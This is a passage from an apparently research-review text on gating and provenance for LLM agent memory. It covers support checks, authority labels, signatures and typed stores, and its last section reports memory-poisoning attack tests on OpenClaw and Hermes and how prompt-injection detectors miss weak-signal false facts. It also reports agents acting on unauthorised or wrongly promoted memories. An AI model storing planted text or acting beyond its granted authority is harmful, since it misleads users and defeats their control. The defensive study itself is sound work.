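Asking the model repeatedly helps little. On synthetic text, going from one request to ten improved precision by one or two percentage points for two of the four models, and hardly at all for the others. Repeated answers from the same model about the same text are not independent evidence, since the model can make the same mistake each time. The threshold matters more. With Qwen2.5-32B, raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 cut contamination from 6.9% to 1.2%. *MemGuard* (2026), which is designed for lessons from completed tasks rather than user preferences, repeats its check only when the first verdict is uncertain.

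A faster variant uses a yes-or-no question and a single pass through the model. It computes the score from the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers, without generating any text. The score is *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no)).

To test the gate, the researchers took facts from two collections of long conversations, LoCoMo and MSC, and changed one detail in each fact. For example, "Caroline moved from Sweden 4 years ago" became "Caroline moved from Germany 4 years ago." The agent received both versions as chat messages, so half of the test facts were wrong. The table shows the results with Qwen2.5-32B. The synthetic test used 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect facts.

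| Test | Contamination without the gate | Contamination with the gate | Share of correct facts stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered LoCoMo (50 pairs) | 50% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Altered MSC (41 pairs) | 50% | 36.7% | 93% |
| Synthetic text | 50% | 1.2% | 100% |

On LoCoMo, these percentages mean that the gate admitted 15 of the 50 altered facts and rejected 21 of the 50 correct ones. On MSC, it rejected only 3 of the 41 correct facts but admitted 22 of the 41 altered ones. With only 50 and 41 pairs, a few different decisions would change the rates noticeably. Other models did better on LoCoMo. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, reduced contamination to 19.0% while storing 68% of the correct facts.

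The conversation tests were easier than ordinary use because the researchers had already placed the correct version of each fact in the agent's memory, where the gate looked for evidence. A real agent learning something new about a user would have no correct version to compare it with. However, the scoring was too harsh in one respect. When the gate admitted "Melanie is into pottery", this counted as an error because the statement came from an altered fact, even though the memory listed pottery among Melanie's hobbies.

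The share of correct facts stored differs so much between the two collections because the MSC facts are explicit and self-contained, whereas many LoCoMo facts are implicit or spread over several turns. The gate gave a score of 0 to the correct fact "Calvin went to a car show with his dad" because the entry it consulted was a longer sentence about something else. The researchers recommend the gate for documents and tool outputs rather than for memories that emerge over a conversation. This seriously limits its use for inferred preferences, which are implicit by definition. On unaltered LoCoMo conversations, however, the gate barely reduced the agent's score on later questions (from 0.271 to 0.267), so its rejections may do less harm in practice than the loss of 42% suggests.

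The 1.2% is best read as an upper bound on how well the gate can perform. The researchers generated the synthetic test from five short, unambiguous texts, including a recipe and a library record, and used each 40 times. Every correct fact was explicit in the text, and the gate was always given the right text, so it didn't have to search. Some false facts contained signs that they were false, such as an added clause saying "which is incorrect". The models that wrote and judged the test also came from the same family.

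### What a check costs in time

A support check adds little delay. With five requests, *ConsistencyGate* took 264–363 milliseconds per candidate, depending on the model, and the single-pass variant took 23–28 milliseconds. At those speeds, checking 20 candidates from a long session one after another would take at most about seven seconds, or about half a second with the single-pass variant. The agent can run the checks in the background, since a user rarely needs a new memory immediately.

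The faster variant is less accurate on conversations, where preferences usually arise. It beat or matched the averaged scores on synthetic text, but the averaged scores did better with all four models on altered LoCoMo conversations. With Qwen, the faster variant left contamination at 40.0%, compared with 34.1% for the averaged scores.

| Check | What it compares | Model calls per check | Treatment of inferences |
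|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Words of the value, in order | 0 | Rejects any that need a new word |
| Joshi | Overlap, exact values, subject, negation | 0 | Passes those close to the source's wording |
| *MemBubble* | Whose stance it is, its direction and its object | 1 | Passes clearly implied stances |
| *ConsistencyGate* | Overall support | 5, or 1 in the fast variant | Often rejects implicit facts |

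The table leaves out the calls that a memory writer makes to extract candidates in the first place.

### Evidence outside the cited passage

Altering details in a memory tests whether a gate detects a wrong name or date, but memory writers also make subtler mistakes. *Memory Is a Derivation* looks for these in 400 unedited memories, half from LoCoMo and half from HaluMem, using an audit framework called DerivAudit.

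DerivAudit breaks each memory into the parts that must all be true for the memory to be true. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence of the move, the job and the causal link between them. Two separate instances of a language model judged each part, and a third resolved their disagreements without knowing which instance had given which answer. A memory counted as supported only if the evidence supported every part. People who reviewed a sample of these labels agreed with 96.0% of them.

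The researchers labelled every memory twice. The first time, the only evidence was the passages the memory writer had cited. The second time, they added as many as 12 related passages from earlier in the history. They excluded anything said later and did not count earlier memories as independent evidence, so that a stored guess could not serve as evidence for itself.

The cited passages were insufficient for 42.5% of the LoCoMo memories and 51.0% of the HaluMem memories. Searching the wider history found support for about 60% of these cases in both collections, raising the share of supported memories from 53.5% to 79.5% for LoCoMo and from 47.0% to 77.0% for HaluMem. A gate that checks only the cited passages therefore cannot distinguish a claim without evidence from a true claim with too few citations, so a failed check does not necessarily mean the memory was invented.

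Nine memories remained unresolved, partly because a search that finds nothing does not prove that no evidence exists. Of the other 391, the wider history supported 313 and did not support 78. The researchers then had three language models act as gates on these 391 memories. Each model made its decisions in three ways: from the citations alone, from the wider history, and from the wider history with a list of the memory's separate requirements.

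| Model and evidence | Unsupported memories admitted | Supported memories kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, citations only | 84.6% | 90.4% |
| Qwen, wider history | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| Qwen, wider history and list | 76.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemma, citations only | 66.7% | 83.7% |
| Gemma, wider history | 76.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemma, wider history and list | 59.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama, citations only | 83.3% | 94.6% |
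| Llama, wider history | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Llama, wider history and list | 88.5% | 97.4% |

Even with the wider history and the list, the gates admitted between 59% and 89% of the unsupported memories. The wider history helped the gates keep valid memories with incomplete citations. Gemma kept 58.0% of these when given only the citations and 95.5% when given the wider history. But for Gemma and Llama, the wider history also increased the share of unsupported memories admitted, apparently because more related text gives a model more grounds for accepting a memory.

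### The Gemma gate in numbers

The Gemma gate with the wider history and the list did best at stopping unsupported memories. Applied to the 391 memories, its rates give these approximate counts:

| | Candidates | Stored | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 313 | 294 | 19 |
| Unsupported | 78 | 46 | 32 |
| Total | 391 | 340 | 51 |

The gate reduces the share of stored memories that are unsupported from 20% (78 of 391) to 13.5% (46 of 340). However, 19 of the 51 memories it rejects, more than a third, are valid.

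The other two models do worse. With Llama, the gate blocks about 9 unsupported memories and about 8 supported ones. With Qwen, it blocks about 18 unsupported memories and about 29 supported ones. The share of stored memories that are wrong falls only slightly, to 18.4% with Llama and 17.4% with Qwen.

These counts depend on each model's threshold. The researchers tuned Qwen's threshold, but for Gemma and Llama they took whichever answer had the higher probability. Without tuning, Qwen admitted 96–99% of the false candidates. Developers can't assume that one model's threshold will work for another, or that a larger model will make a better gate.

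### True pieces in a false combination

Many of the undetected errors combine true statements. In one LoCoMo conversation, Tim says he is learning the violin and, elsewhere, that he has been playing the piano again for about four months. The stored memory is that he has been learning the violin for about four months. A HaluMem user, Sharon Brown, wants to found a sports academy and has supportive friends. The stored memory is that she is actively building the academy and that her friends support that effort.

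To study this pattern, the researchers built 70 sets of four examples, varying within each set whether the memory was valid and whether its evidence was in one place or spread over the history. When the evidence was spread out, Qwen detected only 8.6% of the invalid memories with a single overall judgement and 11.4% with the list of requirements. The researchers call this the distributed-evidence paradox. A gate has to combine scattered passages to recognise many valid memories, but a false combination is harder to reject when each passage is plausible on its own.

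When the researchers replaced the plausible passages with irrelevant ones of the same length, Qwen accepted 0–10% of the invalid memories instead of 65–88%, so long text was not the main cause. It also usually detected when they removed all the evidence for a valid memory. The model seems to accept a memory when the text mentions each part of it, even if the text doesn't connect those parts.

An agent could easily make the same mistake about the wedding guest. The user took a dawn flight and, in another conversation, mentioned enjoying quiet mornings. The agent might write "The user prefers early flights because mornings are quiet", which draws on both facts even though the user never connected them.

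Splitting a memory into separate claims makes unsupported connections between them harder to catch if the split discards those connections. In a test with 512 constructed memories, Qwen caught 60.8% of unsupported connections when it judged the whole memory, but only 16.5% when it judged the claims one by one. Gemma's rate fell from 93.7% to zero. A format that spelled out the connections worked well for Qwen but made Gemma reject all 39 valid memories that needed more than one passage to support them.

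*Memory Is a Derivation* also includes a short proof that a gate cannot rely on scoring passages one at a time and taking the best match. If two passages support a memory together but neither does alone, every individual score stays below the threshold and the gate rejects the memory. Such a gate would reject most preferences inferred from repeated behaviour, because three dawn bookings may show a habit that no single booking can.

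### When more checking loses valid memories

Developers may be tempted to lengthen the list of requirements. The researchers tested the effect of a longer list by adding two or four details that were true but not part of the memory. The memory and its evidence stayed the same, so a reliable gate's verdict should not have changed.

| Model | No added details | Two added details | Four added details |
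|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99.4% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Gemma | 93.3% | 12.1% | 2.6% |
| Llama | 97.4% | not tested | 35.5% |

The percentages show the share of valid memories the gate accepted. Qwen's verdicts hardly changed, although its confidence fell for almost every memory. Gemma and Llama rejected most of the memories they had accepted before. Some of this drop may be an artefact, because the extra details came from other memories of the same conversation, and it may be reasonable to reject a memory when the listed details don't fit it. Still, Gemma was the best gate in the main test, and adding two irrelevant lines made it nearly useless.

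Checking each requirement in a separate call used 2.2 times as many tokens, and Qwen detected 29.1% of unsupported connections, about half as many as with a single judgement.

### What each error costs later

The experiments with correct, distorted and missing memories, mentioned earlier, help weigh the 32 blocked errors against the 19 lost memories. The researchers used 39 pairs of memories and two kinds of question: those whose answer the distortion changed, and those whose answer only the memory contained. The table gives the increase in failures compared with supplying the correct memory.

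| Reader model | Distorted memory | Missing memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +93.0 points | +99.5 points |
| Qwen | +83.8 points | +92.8 points |
| Llama | +92.2 points | +94.9 points |

By these numbers, losing a memory is at least as harmful as distorting it. But the researchers chose questions that depended entirely on the memory, so the results show what happens when a memory matters, not how often it does. The researchers had already confirmed that each model would normally report when a memory was absent, so a missing memory probably led to many answers of "I don't know", whereas a distorted memory led to a wrong answer.

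If every memory is equally likely to matter, the counts give a rough break-even point. The Gemma gate is worthwhile if a false memory does at least 0.6 times as much harm as a missing one (19 divided by 32). The break-even ratio is about 0.9 for Llama and about 1.6 for Qwen. A false preference that silently filters flight results may well do more than 1.6 times the harm of having to ask again. The Qwen gate is much less obviously worthwhile for a preference about the tone of a greeting.

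### Drift after storage

All these tests concern the first version of a memory, before consolidation rewrites it. *Memory Is a Derivation* tracked errors in naturally generated memories over several rounds. When Gemma wrote the memories, 8.4% had the wrong timing after extraction and 69.7% by the fourth round. The rate of errors about whether something was planned, uncertain or real rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. With Qwen, both rates exceeded 90% by the fourth round. The sets of memories and some settings differed between rounds, so these figures show a trend but don't isolate its cause.

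*Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) uses controlled experiments to compare two forms of the same user statement, such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". The first form suggests that the job may be temporary. In 210 of 381 pairs, the memory writer changed the first form to a plain "works" and left the second intact. It never changed the second to "is working" while leaving the first intact. The memory systems mem0, Graphiti and Letta, using DeepSeek V4 Flash to write memories, also lost the cue in 38% to 69% of the statements that contained it.

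A support check would probably pass "the user works at Corvida", since the sentence is true when the agent writes it. But changing "is working" to "works" removes a cue that the job may be temporary, which can matter months later. One model, GLM-5.2, acted without asking the user on 64% of the notes with "works" and 40% of those with "is working". Other models showed a smaller difference, none, or in one case the reverse. The same change in wording could make "I'm taking early flights this month" read as a standing habit.

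Rewriting can also remove doubt. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave mem0 and LangMem a remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator. Both stored the promotion as an established fact every time, but a store that kept the original words preserved the hedge. In a constructed test of access requests, five models wrongly granted 81% of requests when the memory was an unhedged statement that Alice was an administrator. When the statement was hedged with "probably", two models granted none and the other three granted 24–40%.

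This also happened without an attacker. In one version, Alice had been an administrator, but the agent never saw the session in which she lost that status. Claude Sonnet 4.6 granted 69% of the requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the correction came in the same session, it granted none. Kwon's scenarios are few and deliberately make the decision depend on one memory, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary assistants. But the results show that the wording of a memory can matter more than its recorded source, since adding "a user states" to the flat claim changed little for most of the models. Adding an "unverified" label afterwards was also unreliable, which is a reason to preserve the user's uncertainty when writing the memory.

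Some preferences disappear without being checked by a gate, which has the same effect as a false rejection. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows a user's loyalty to a skincare brand through a running summary with a word limit. In session 8, the line about the brand was 40% of the way through the summary. By session 30 it had moved to 93%, and during the next five sessions the system cut it off along with the end of the text. By session 50, the only remaining line about skincare concerned the user's niece.

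It is less clear how often rewriting makes preferences stronger. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example, but no measurement, of how a mild preference could become an intense one over repeated summaries. *TrajWiki* (2026) offers some evidence against general decay. Its memories keep their history and links to their sources, and most stayed fairly similar in meaning from the first version to the latest. The paper measured this by comparing numerical representations of the texts, which may well miss a lost "probably" or a change from "is working" to "works".

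The number of times a memory is rewritten seems to matter. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to 19 puzzles it could already solve without memory. When the model turned all the solutions into lessons in one pass, it still solved every puzzle. When it updated its lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. Because the solutions were correct, bad input can't explain this decline. In a longer test, agents that controlled their own memory improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 fell from a peak of 80% to 68%, below the 78% it had scored without memory, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 58% to 48% but stayed above its starting point of 40%. These memories held lessons about puzzles, not user preferences. Keeping the original episodes worked about as well as the methods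 that distilled them into lessons.

A gate can guard against drift by checking every rewrite of a memory against the original conversation, since comparing it only with the previous version would let small changes accumulate. The agent therefore has to keep the source text, or at least the passages behind each memory, as Eywa does. Each check can also wrongly reject a valid memory. If the Gemma gate kept 93.9% of valid memories each time and its mistakes were independent, only about 78% would remain after four checks. The agent can avoid most of that loss by keeping the earlier wording when a rewrite fails the check, instead of deleting the memory.

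## Formal arguments: what a record of origin can guarantee

A support check lets through the travel website's claim about this user's tastes, so a gate also has to consider the claim's provenance. Developers use provenance to answer three separate questions: who supplied the content, what has happened to it since, and whether that source may set this kind of preference. Even if an airline sent a booking confirmation and the agent stored it unaltered, the airline has no authority over whether the user likes flying at dawn. Cryptography helps identify the supplier and detect later changes, but somebody has to decide what each source may set. Ding and colleagues point out that surveys of agent memory treat writing as an operation on content, and overlook that an entry should be assigned its authority when it is written.

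### The least trusted input sets the limit

In a 1977 report on computer security, Kenneth Biba described a policy under which anything that reads untrusted data becomes untrusted itself. Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *ClawMMU*, apply this policy to agent memory. If an agent derives a memory *m* from inputs *x*₁ to *xₙ*, then:

authority(*m*) = min(authority(*x*₁), …, authority(*xₙ*))

Hu and colleagues have designed, but not yet built, a system in which a derived memory is no more trustworthy than its least trusted input. The system lists every input as an origin and lets the agent use the memory only where it may use all of those inputs. Only the user can raise an entry's authority, by approving it directly or in advance.

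Suppose the agent reads a travel page while planning a trip to Leeds, summarises it, and merges the summary with the user's own words.

| Step | Resulting text | Inputs | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads a travel page | "Travellers like you prefer early flights" | Web page | Low |
| The agent summarises the page | "Prefers early flights" | Web page | Low |
| The user writes a message | "I have to be in Leeds by noon on Friday" | User | High |
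| The agent merges the two | "Has to be in Leeds by noon on Friday and prefers early flights" | Web page, user | Low |

After the merge, the preference still has the website's low authority, even if it now sounds like something the user said. The deadline, which the user stated outright, has dropped to the same level because it shares an entry with text from the web.

### When a summary drops the label

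If the agent stores an inference such as "The user prefers early flights" without a label saying it was inferred, the entry is identical to one the user stated outright. Any gate *g* that checks only the text must then return the same result for both, however good its language model is, because *g*(*m*₁) = *g*(*m*₂) whenever *m*₁ = *m*₂.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, reached a similar result by using a computer to search every state of a small model of agent memory. Gates that relied on content failed after three steps, when the agent stored untrusted text, paraphrased it and acted on it. A gate that fixed each entry's origin at the time of writing stayed safe in all 3,270 reachable states. In that design, an untrusted entry can support a consequential action only if two independent trusted sources back it or the user authorises that specific action.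 The model has three memory slots and at most two sessions, and Louck extends the result to larger systems partly by hand. The results all assume that the system labels incoming text correctly.

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) claims a broader theorem, that an attacker can always phrase a false entry so that it passes any fixed content filter. As worded, this is too strong, because a filter that rejects everything admits no false entries. The narrower argument from identical entries doesn't have this problem.

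Agents often lose these labels. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 350 pairs of conversation histories, with the same claim in both histories of each pair. The user states the claim in one history, while in the other it comes from a tool, an outside report or the assistant, and the user never adopts it. The researchers ran the histories through seven memory-writing prompts, using each prompt with seven language models. Several of the prompts were adapted from systems such as Mem0, LangMem and Letta. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some of the unadopted claims were stored with more authority than their source justified, for example as the user's own preference. The remaining combination stored none of the unadopted claims.

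On average, the memory writers dropped 74.0% of the unadopted claims, kept 8.2% with their limits intact and promoted 17.8%, so about two thirds of the surviving claims gained authority. That share of promoted claims was low partly because the writers dropped so many. When the researchers told them which passage to keep, the promoted share rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. Instructions to preserve the source and the user's endorsement brought it down to 9.9%.

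Losing the label affects how models later act on the claims. When given the bare claims and a task that depended on them, models acted on 50.3% of the claims without authority and 49.4% of those with it, so they did not distinguish between the two kinds. Naming the source in the memory's wording reduced the rate for claims without authority only to 40.5%. Combining that wording with a separate, structured authority label reduced it to 2.7%, while models still acted on 53.9% of the claims with authority.

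The agent has to attach the origin label before it summarises. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) filtered memories for signs of their origin after an ordinary summary. This blocked no additional attacks because the summary had already removed those signs.

### One label for each claim

Xu and colleagues apply the integrity rule to each claim separately, so a claim has no more authority than the least trusted source supporting it. In the Leeds entry, the deadline would keep the user's authority and only the preference would have the website's. *AgentKernel* (2026) likewise labels memories individually instead of giving every memory in a session the session's worst label.

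Coarser labels block legitimate actions as well as unauthorised ones. In one of Zhan and colleagues' comparisons, every memory took the lowest label found anywhere in the conversation. Models then carried out 5.1% of the unauthorised actions and 5.1% of the legitimate ones, so the agents were safer only because they did very little.

Finer labels require the system to identify which inputs support which claim, which is difficult because a model that reads a web page and a message together may let the page influence any sentence it writes. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) estimates the influence of each earlier memory on a new one and passes on the untrusted label when the estimate reaches a threshold. In a simulated chain where the estimates weakened at each step, a threshold of 0.30 looked safe for one step, but five steps required 0.10 or lower. A threshold that low will also spread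 the label to more harmless entries.

*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the estimate where possible. When a user asks the agent to remember something, the system extracts the claim from the user's sentences alone, with no outside text in the model's input, so the website can't have influenced it. If the input did include outside text, the claim gets the lowest authority of any source in that input. A request such as "keep the settings in this document" raises the authority of only the claims it refers to.

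### What a signature proves

Labels are no use if an intruder can edit them or add entries directly to the database. Signed writes address this. Sharma has a trusted server use a secret key *K* to compute a tag for every memory:

tag = HMAC*ₖ*(content, session, time)

HMAC is a standard function that uses a secret key to produce a fingerprint of a text, called a tag. When the agent retrieves a memory, the system verifies the tag and discards the entry if it doesn't match. An intruder who changes "late" to "early", or inserts a new line, would have to produce a valid tag without the key, which has at most a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of succeeding. A valid tag guarantees that the entry passed through the signing server and has not changed since. Ouyang and Hou's signatures go further by covering every field of the entry, including who wrote it and its trust level.

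However, a signature doesn't show that the content is true, or even that the signer thought of it. If the agent summarises the travel page as "The user prefers early flights" and signs the result, the signature is valid because the agent did write the sentence. Ouyang and Hou note that a system checking only signatures can't tell such an entry from a harmless summary.

Tools have the same weakness. A record of origin can prove that an event came from a calendar, but the person who sent the invitation wrote the text. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), attacks routed through a trusted tool succeeded every time when the text took on the tool's trust level, and never when it kept the level of its original source. The paper leaves tracking the original source to future work.

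An authenticated source can also be honestly mistaken. Users misremember and change their minds, but a signature on "I like early flights" remains valid even if the statement was wrong or is no longer true. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a user's mistaken statement keeps the user's full authority in their system. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that tamper-evident memory formats can reveal that an entry has changed but not that its content is harmful.

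### Controlling who can write

Sharma's check runs at retrieval, so the store can still contain unsigned entries. *Structural Write-Path Control for Non-Formation in Agent Persistent Memory* describes a stricter design, Mediated Write-Path, in which only the gate holds the credential to write. This design guarantees that a rejected candidate creates no database row, search index entry or new version number. The guarantee held in all 150 attack trials.

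The paper compares it with a system that applies the same policy but writes first and rolls back afterwards. Rollback removed the stored entry, but by then the version number had advanced and the rejected candidate had been visible.

The guarantee covers only what happens to rejected candidates, so the gate may still accept candidates it should reject. In tests, it admitted every entry that came from a permitted source and contained no suspicious keywords. The protection also depends on correct labels. With random errors in 20% of the labels, rejected candidates left no trace in at least 86.7% of the trials that depended on labels, but the protection collapsed when attackers forged labels.

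*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) enforces rules about origin in the database itself. The software sorts candidate entries into seven classes and provides signing keys for five, including explicit user statements, statements the user has confirmed, verified tool results and inferences. The other two classes, the model's own narration and untrusted tool text, have no key, and the database rejects any entry without a valid signature. In a test of 300 writes, the database accepted all 200 authorised entries and blocked 50 entries of narration and 50 with forged keys.

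This test shows that the software enforces its rule, but not that it puts candidates in the right class. The distinction matters because inferences do have a key. The same sentence from a language model, "The user prefers early flights", could be narration or an inference, so the database's decision depends on how the software classifies it. Maxwell also excludes tools that report success but misreport what they did.

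### Keeping evidence apart from belief

Typed memory stores different kinds of content separately. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MemIR, a system that stores verbatim passages, cues for finding them (such as names and dates), and claims. Only claims can serve as facts when the agent answers a question, and each claim must cite at least one stored passage. Formally, ∅ ≠ sup(*x*) ⊆ *S* for every claim *x*, where *S* is the set of stored passages and sup(*x*) is the set of passages that *x* cites.

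With this structure, the agent can keep the wedding booking as evidence without inferring anything about the user's tastes. But the rule guarantees only that a claim cites a passage. A language model writes the claims, and it could write "The user prefers early flights", cite the booking confirmation, and satisfy the rule. Jin and colleagues tested the system on recall. It averaged 48.3 on the BEAM-100K benchmark, compared with 40.7 for the next best system. They did not test it against attacks.

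Types alone don't preserve authority. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tests memories of who may do what in an organisation, with no attacker involved. In one case, a manager allows a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a caterer, and later restricts the permission to lunches. A purchasing record then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The memory writer adds refreshments to the permission, and a later $6,000 order goes through.

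When memory writers updated typed records step by step, agents carried out 27.7% of unauthorised requests, compared with 14.9% for free text. When the writers saw the whole history at once, the rates were 0.8% for typed records and 1.3% for free text. How the writer updated the memory mattered much more than the memory's format. One advantage of typed records is that a program can compare them with the correct permissions before the agent acts.

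### What strict labels block

Agents also learn useful facts from sources that have no special authority. Suppose a coding agent lists a project's files, finds one created by pnpm, and concludes that the project uses pnpm as its package manager. The user never said so and shouldn't have to. A rule that accepts only the user's words would block this fact along with the website's claim about early flights.

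Li and colleagues tested how defences affect an agent's ability to remember what users ask it to, using 249 explicit requests. With GPT-5.6-terra and no defence, the agent later supplied what it had been asked to remember in 75.9% of cases. With their implementation of Louck's design, this fell to 9.6%, because most of the requests reached the agent alongside outside material and the implementation withheld everything derived from that material. SAFE-Mem scored 86.3%, although part of its advantage may come from better retrieval, since it also stores the user's original wording.

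Louck reports no loss of legitimate tasks. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result, because the legitimate tasks in Louck's benchmark came with the trusted confirmation the design requires. Louck's version is also more lenient than the one Li and colleagues tested, since it lets the agent mention untrusted memories along with their source. When Li and colleagues tested a version that restricted only security-relevant values, it let 39.4% of attacks through.

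Cerruti and colleagues found a similar drawback when filtering permissions. They kept a record only if every source it cited had the authority to grant permission. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague without that authority. Citing more evidence helps an entry pass a support check, but under the least-trusted-input rule each extra citation can only lower the entry's authority or leave it unchanged.

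*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* notes that a cap on low-trust sources blocks accurate corrections by the same mechanism that blocks poisoned ones. Missing provenance data can also block legitimate actions. When Xu and colleagues removed 20% of the data and treated the gaps as untrusted, no unauthorised action got through, but the success rate for legitimate actions fell to 81.4%.

### Letting each source set only certain fields

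The usual answer is to make authority specific to the kind of information. A calendar can establish that an afternoon is free, as Zhan and colleagues put it, without establishing that the user intends to book it. For the examples here, a policy might look like this:

| Source | Bookings | Project settings | Personal preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The airline's booking system | Yes | No | No |
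| The project's files | No | Yes | No |
| A travel website | No | No | No |

This policy lets the agent learn about pnpm and blocks the website's claim. It also limits the damage from a bad source. Someone who tampers with the project's files could mislead the agent about the package manager but not about the user's flight preferences.

SAFE-Mem implements a simpler version with five levels: description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. A model assigns each claim a kind *κ*, and the channel the text arrived through determines its authority *α*. The claim's effective level is *λ* = min(*κ*, *α*). A web page has only description authority, so even if the model labels "travellers like you prefer early flights" as a preference, the agent can report what the page said but can't use it to choose a flight. The system still stores the claim and applies the limit when the agent retrieves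 it.

Five levels are still too coarse for the package manager, because the project's files count as outside material, just like the website. The agent could report that a file mentions pnpm, but SAFE-Mem refuses a tool call if an identifier in it comes only from such reports, so a command using the remembered name might be refused. A table with separate fields solves this, but someone has to write and maintain it for every tool.

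A model also has to decide what each request needs. In Li and colleagues' check, the model separated requests that need only a description from the rest, and its decisions matched human labels on 94.0% of requests. A mistake can be serious, because if the model misread a booking request as a question about what some page said, the check would admit everything in the store. An entry can also be wrong even when it has the right source for its field. After Cerruti and colleagues' source filter, 5.4% of unauthorised requests still appeared permitted, because records citing a legitimate manager misstated the scope of a permission or didn't show that it had ended.

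Many of these designs also protect only risky actions. Xu and colleagues' policy requires the user's confirmation for a purchase but lets a read-only action rely on a memory from an outside page. This is reasonable for preventing theft, but a flight search is read-only, so the user's supposed preference, taken from the website, could still lead the agent to hide every afternoon flight.

The agent's own inference is the hardest case for a field policy, and the designs differ on how to treat it. Hu and colleagues give the model the lowest authority of any source, because outside text can steer what it writes. Since a model writes every inferred preference, their rule in effect requires the user to approve each one. Louck gives the agent's entries a middle level, at which they can inform answers but not authorise payments. Li and colleagues give a claim the user's full authority if the model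 extracted it only from the user's words. Their approach preserves "vegetarian" when the user writes "I haven't eaten meat or fish in ten years", but it gives the same authority to a mistaken inference from the user's words. Origin can't distinguish correct inferences from mistaken ones, so the gate still needs to check whether the user's words support the claim.

Asking the user gives a stronger guarantee. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) prove that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either one the user typed or one the user approved, character for character, for that tool. A computer checked the single-user core of the proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs. They use "trust" to mean "provenance and authorization, not factual correctness". An approval also has no purpose or end date attached, so if the user approves "earliest departure" in a booking tool for the wedding,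 the agent may reuse that value in the same tool for a holiday without asking again.

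## Attack tests and incidents: gates facing an adversary

Rules about origin protect a memory store only if the agent labels its inputs correctly and every write passes through the gate. Attack tests measure what happens when an attacker tries to break those conditions. In many of these tests, the attacker can only place text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a file, and can't open the store or write as the user.

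### Why plausible content gets through

A classifier can learn to spot an explicit command to save something, because such text looks out of place on a page of hotel opening times. A false fact or preference has no such recognisable form, and the text alone doesn't show whether the claim is true or who is allowed to make it. The agent's own instructions also help the attacker, because an agent told to keep useful information will store a false entry that looks useful.

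Dash and colleagues call these strong-signal and weak-signal attacks, and tested both in MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases. They ran it on the personal agents OpenClaw and Hermes, using GPT-OSS-120B as the model and default memory settings. Each case hides one piece of hostile text in the material for an ordinary task. After the session, a language model checks the store for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. The researchers then make a related request in a new session to see whether the stored entry changes what the agent does.

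| Attack class | Signal | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: acted on | Hermes: stored | Hermes: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Strong | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that waits for an ordinary reply from the user | Strong | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repetition before a summary | Strong | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact that fits the storage policy | Weak | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
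| False record of a past success | Weak | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Extra step in a reusable procedure | Weak | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

The "acted on" rate is a share of the entries that reached the store. The average attack success rate of 50.46% is the midpoint between OpenClaw's 34.25% and Hermes's 66.67%, and it counts every stored entry, whether or not it changed a later session. Multiplying the attack success rate by the "acted on" rate for each class gives the share of attacks that both entered memory and changed a later session. That share was below 10% for every class on OpenClaw, but between 26% and 71% on Hermes.

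Hermes has a looser storage policy than OpenClaw, and it summarises its memory once the text reaches 2,200 characters. It also puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw's model has to call a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents that write and retrieve more freely are easier to poison. This seems right, although the two agents differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. They differ most on false facts, which Hermes stored nearly eight times as often as OpenClaw. Hermes's readiness to store also has benefits, since its memory spared users many needless requests for confirmation in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

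Weak-signal attacks were less effective once stored. Hermes acted on 35–62% of them, compared with 70–93% of strong-signal entries.

All these rates come from a single model. For email, Slack and web pages, the researchers also gave the agent the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted external data. The attacks that succeeded through these channels did so despite the label, which a deployed agent may not have.

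### What prompt-injection detectors miss

Dash and colleagues tested whether four existing defences against prompt injection would also protect memory. They ran the defences, without any changes, on MPBench attacks and harmless text.

| Defence | Strong-signal attacks detected | Weak-signal attacks detected | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
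| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |

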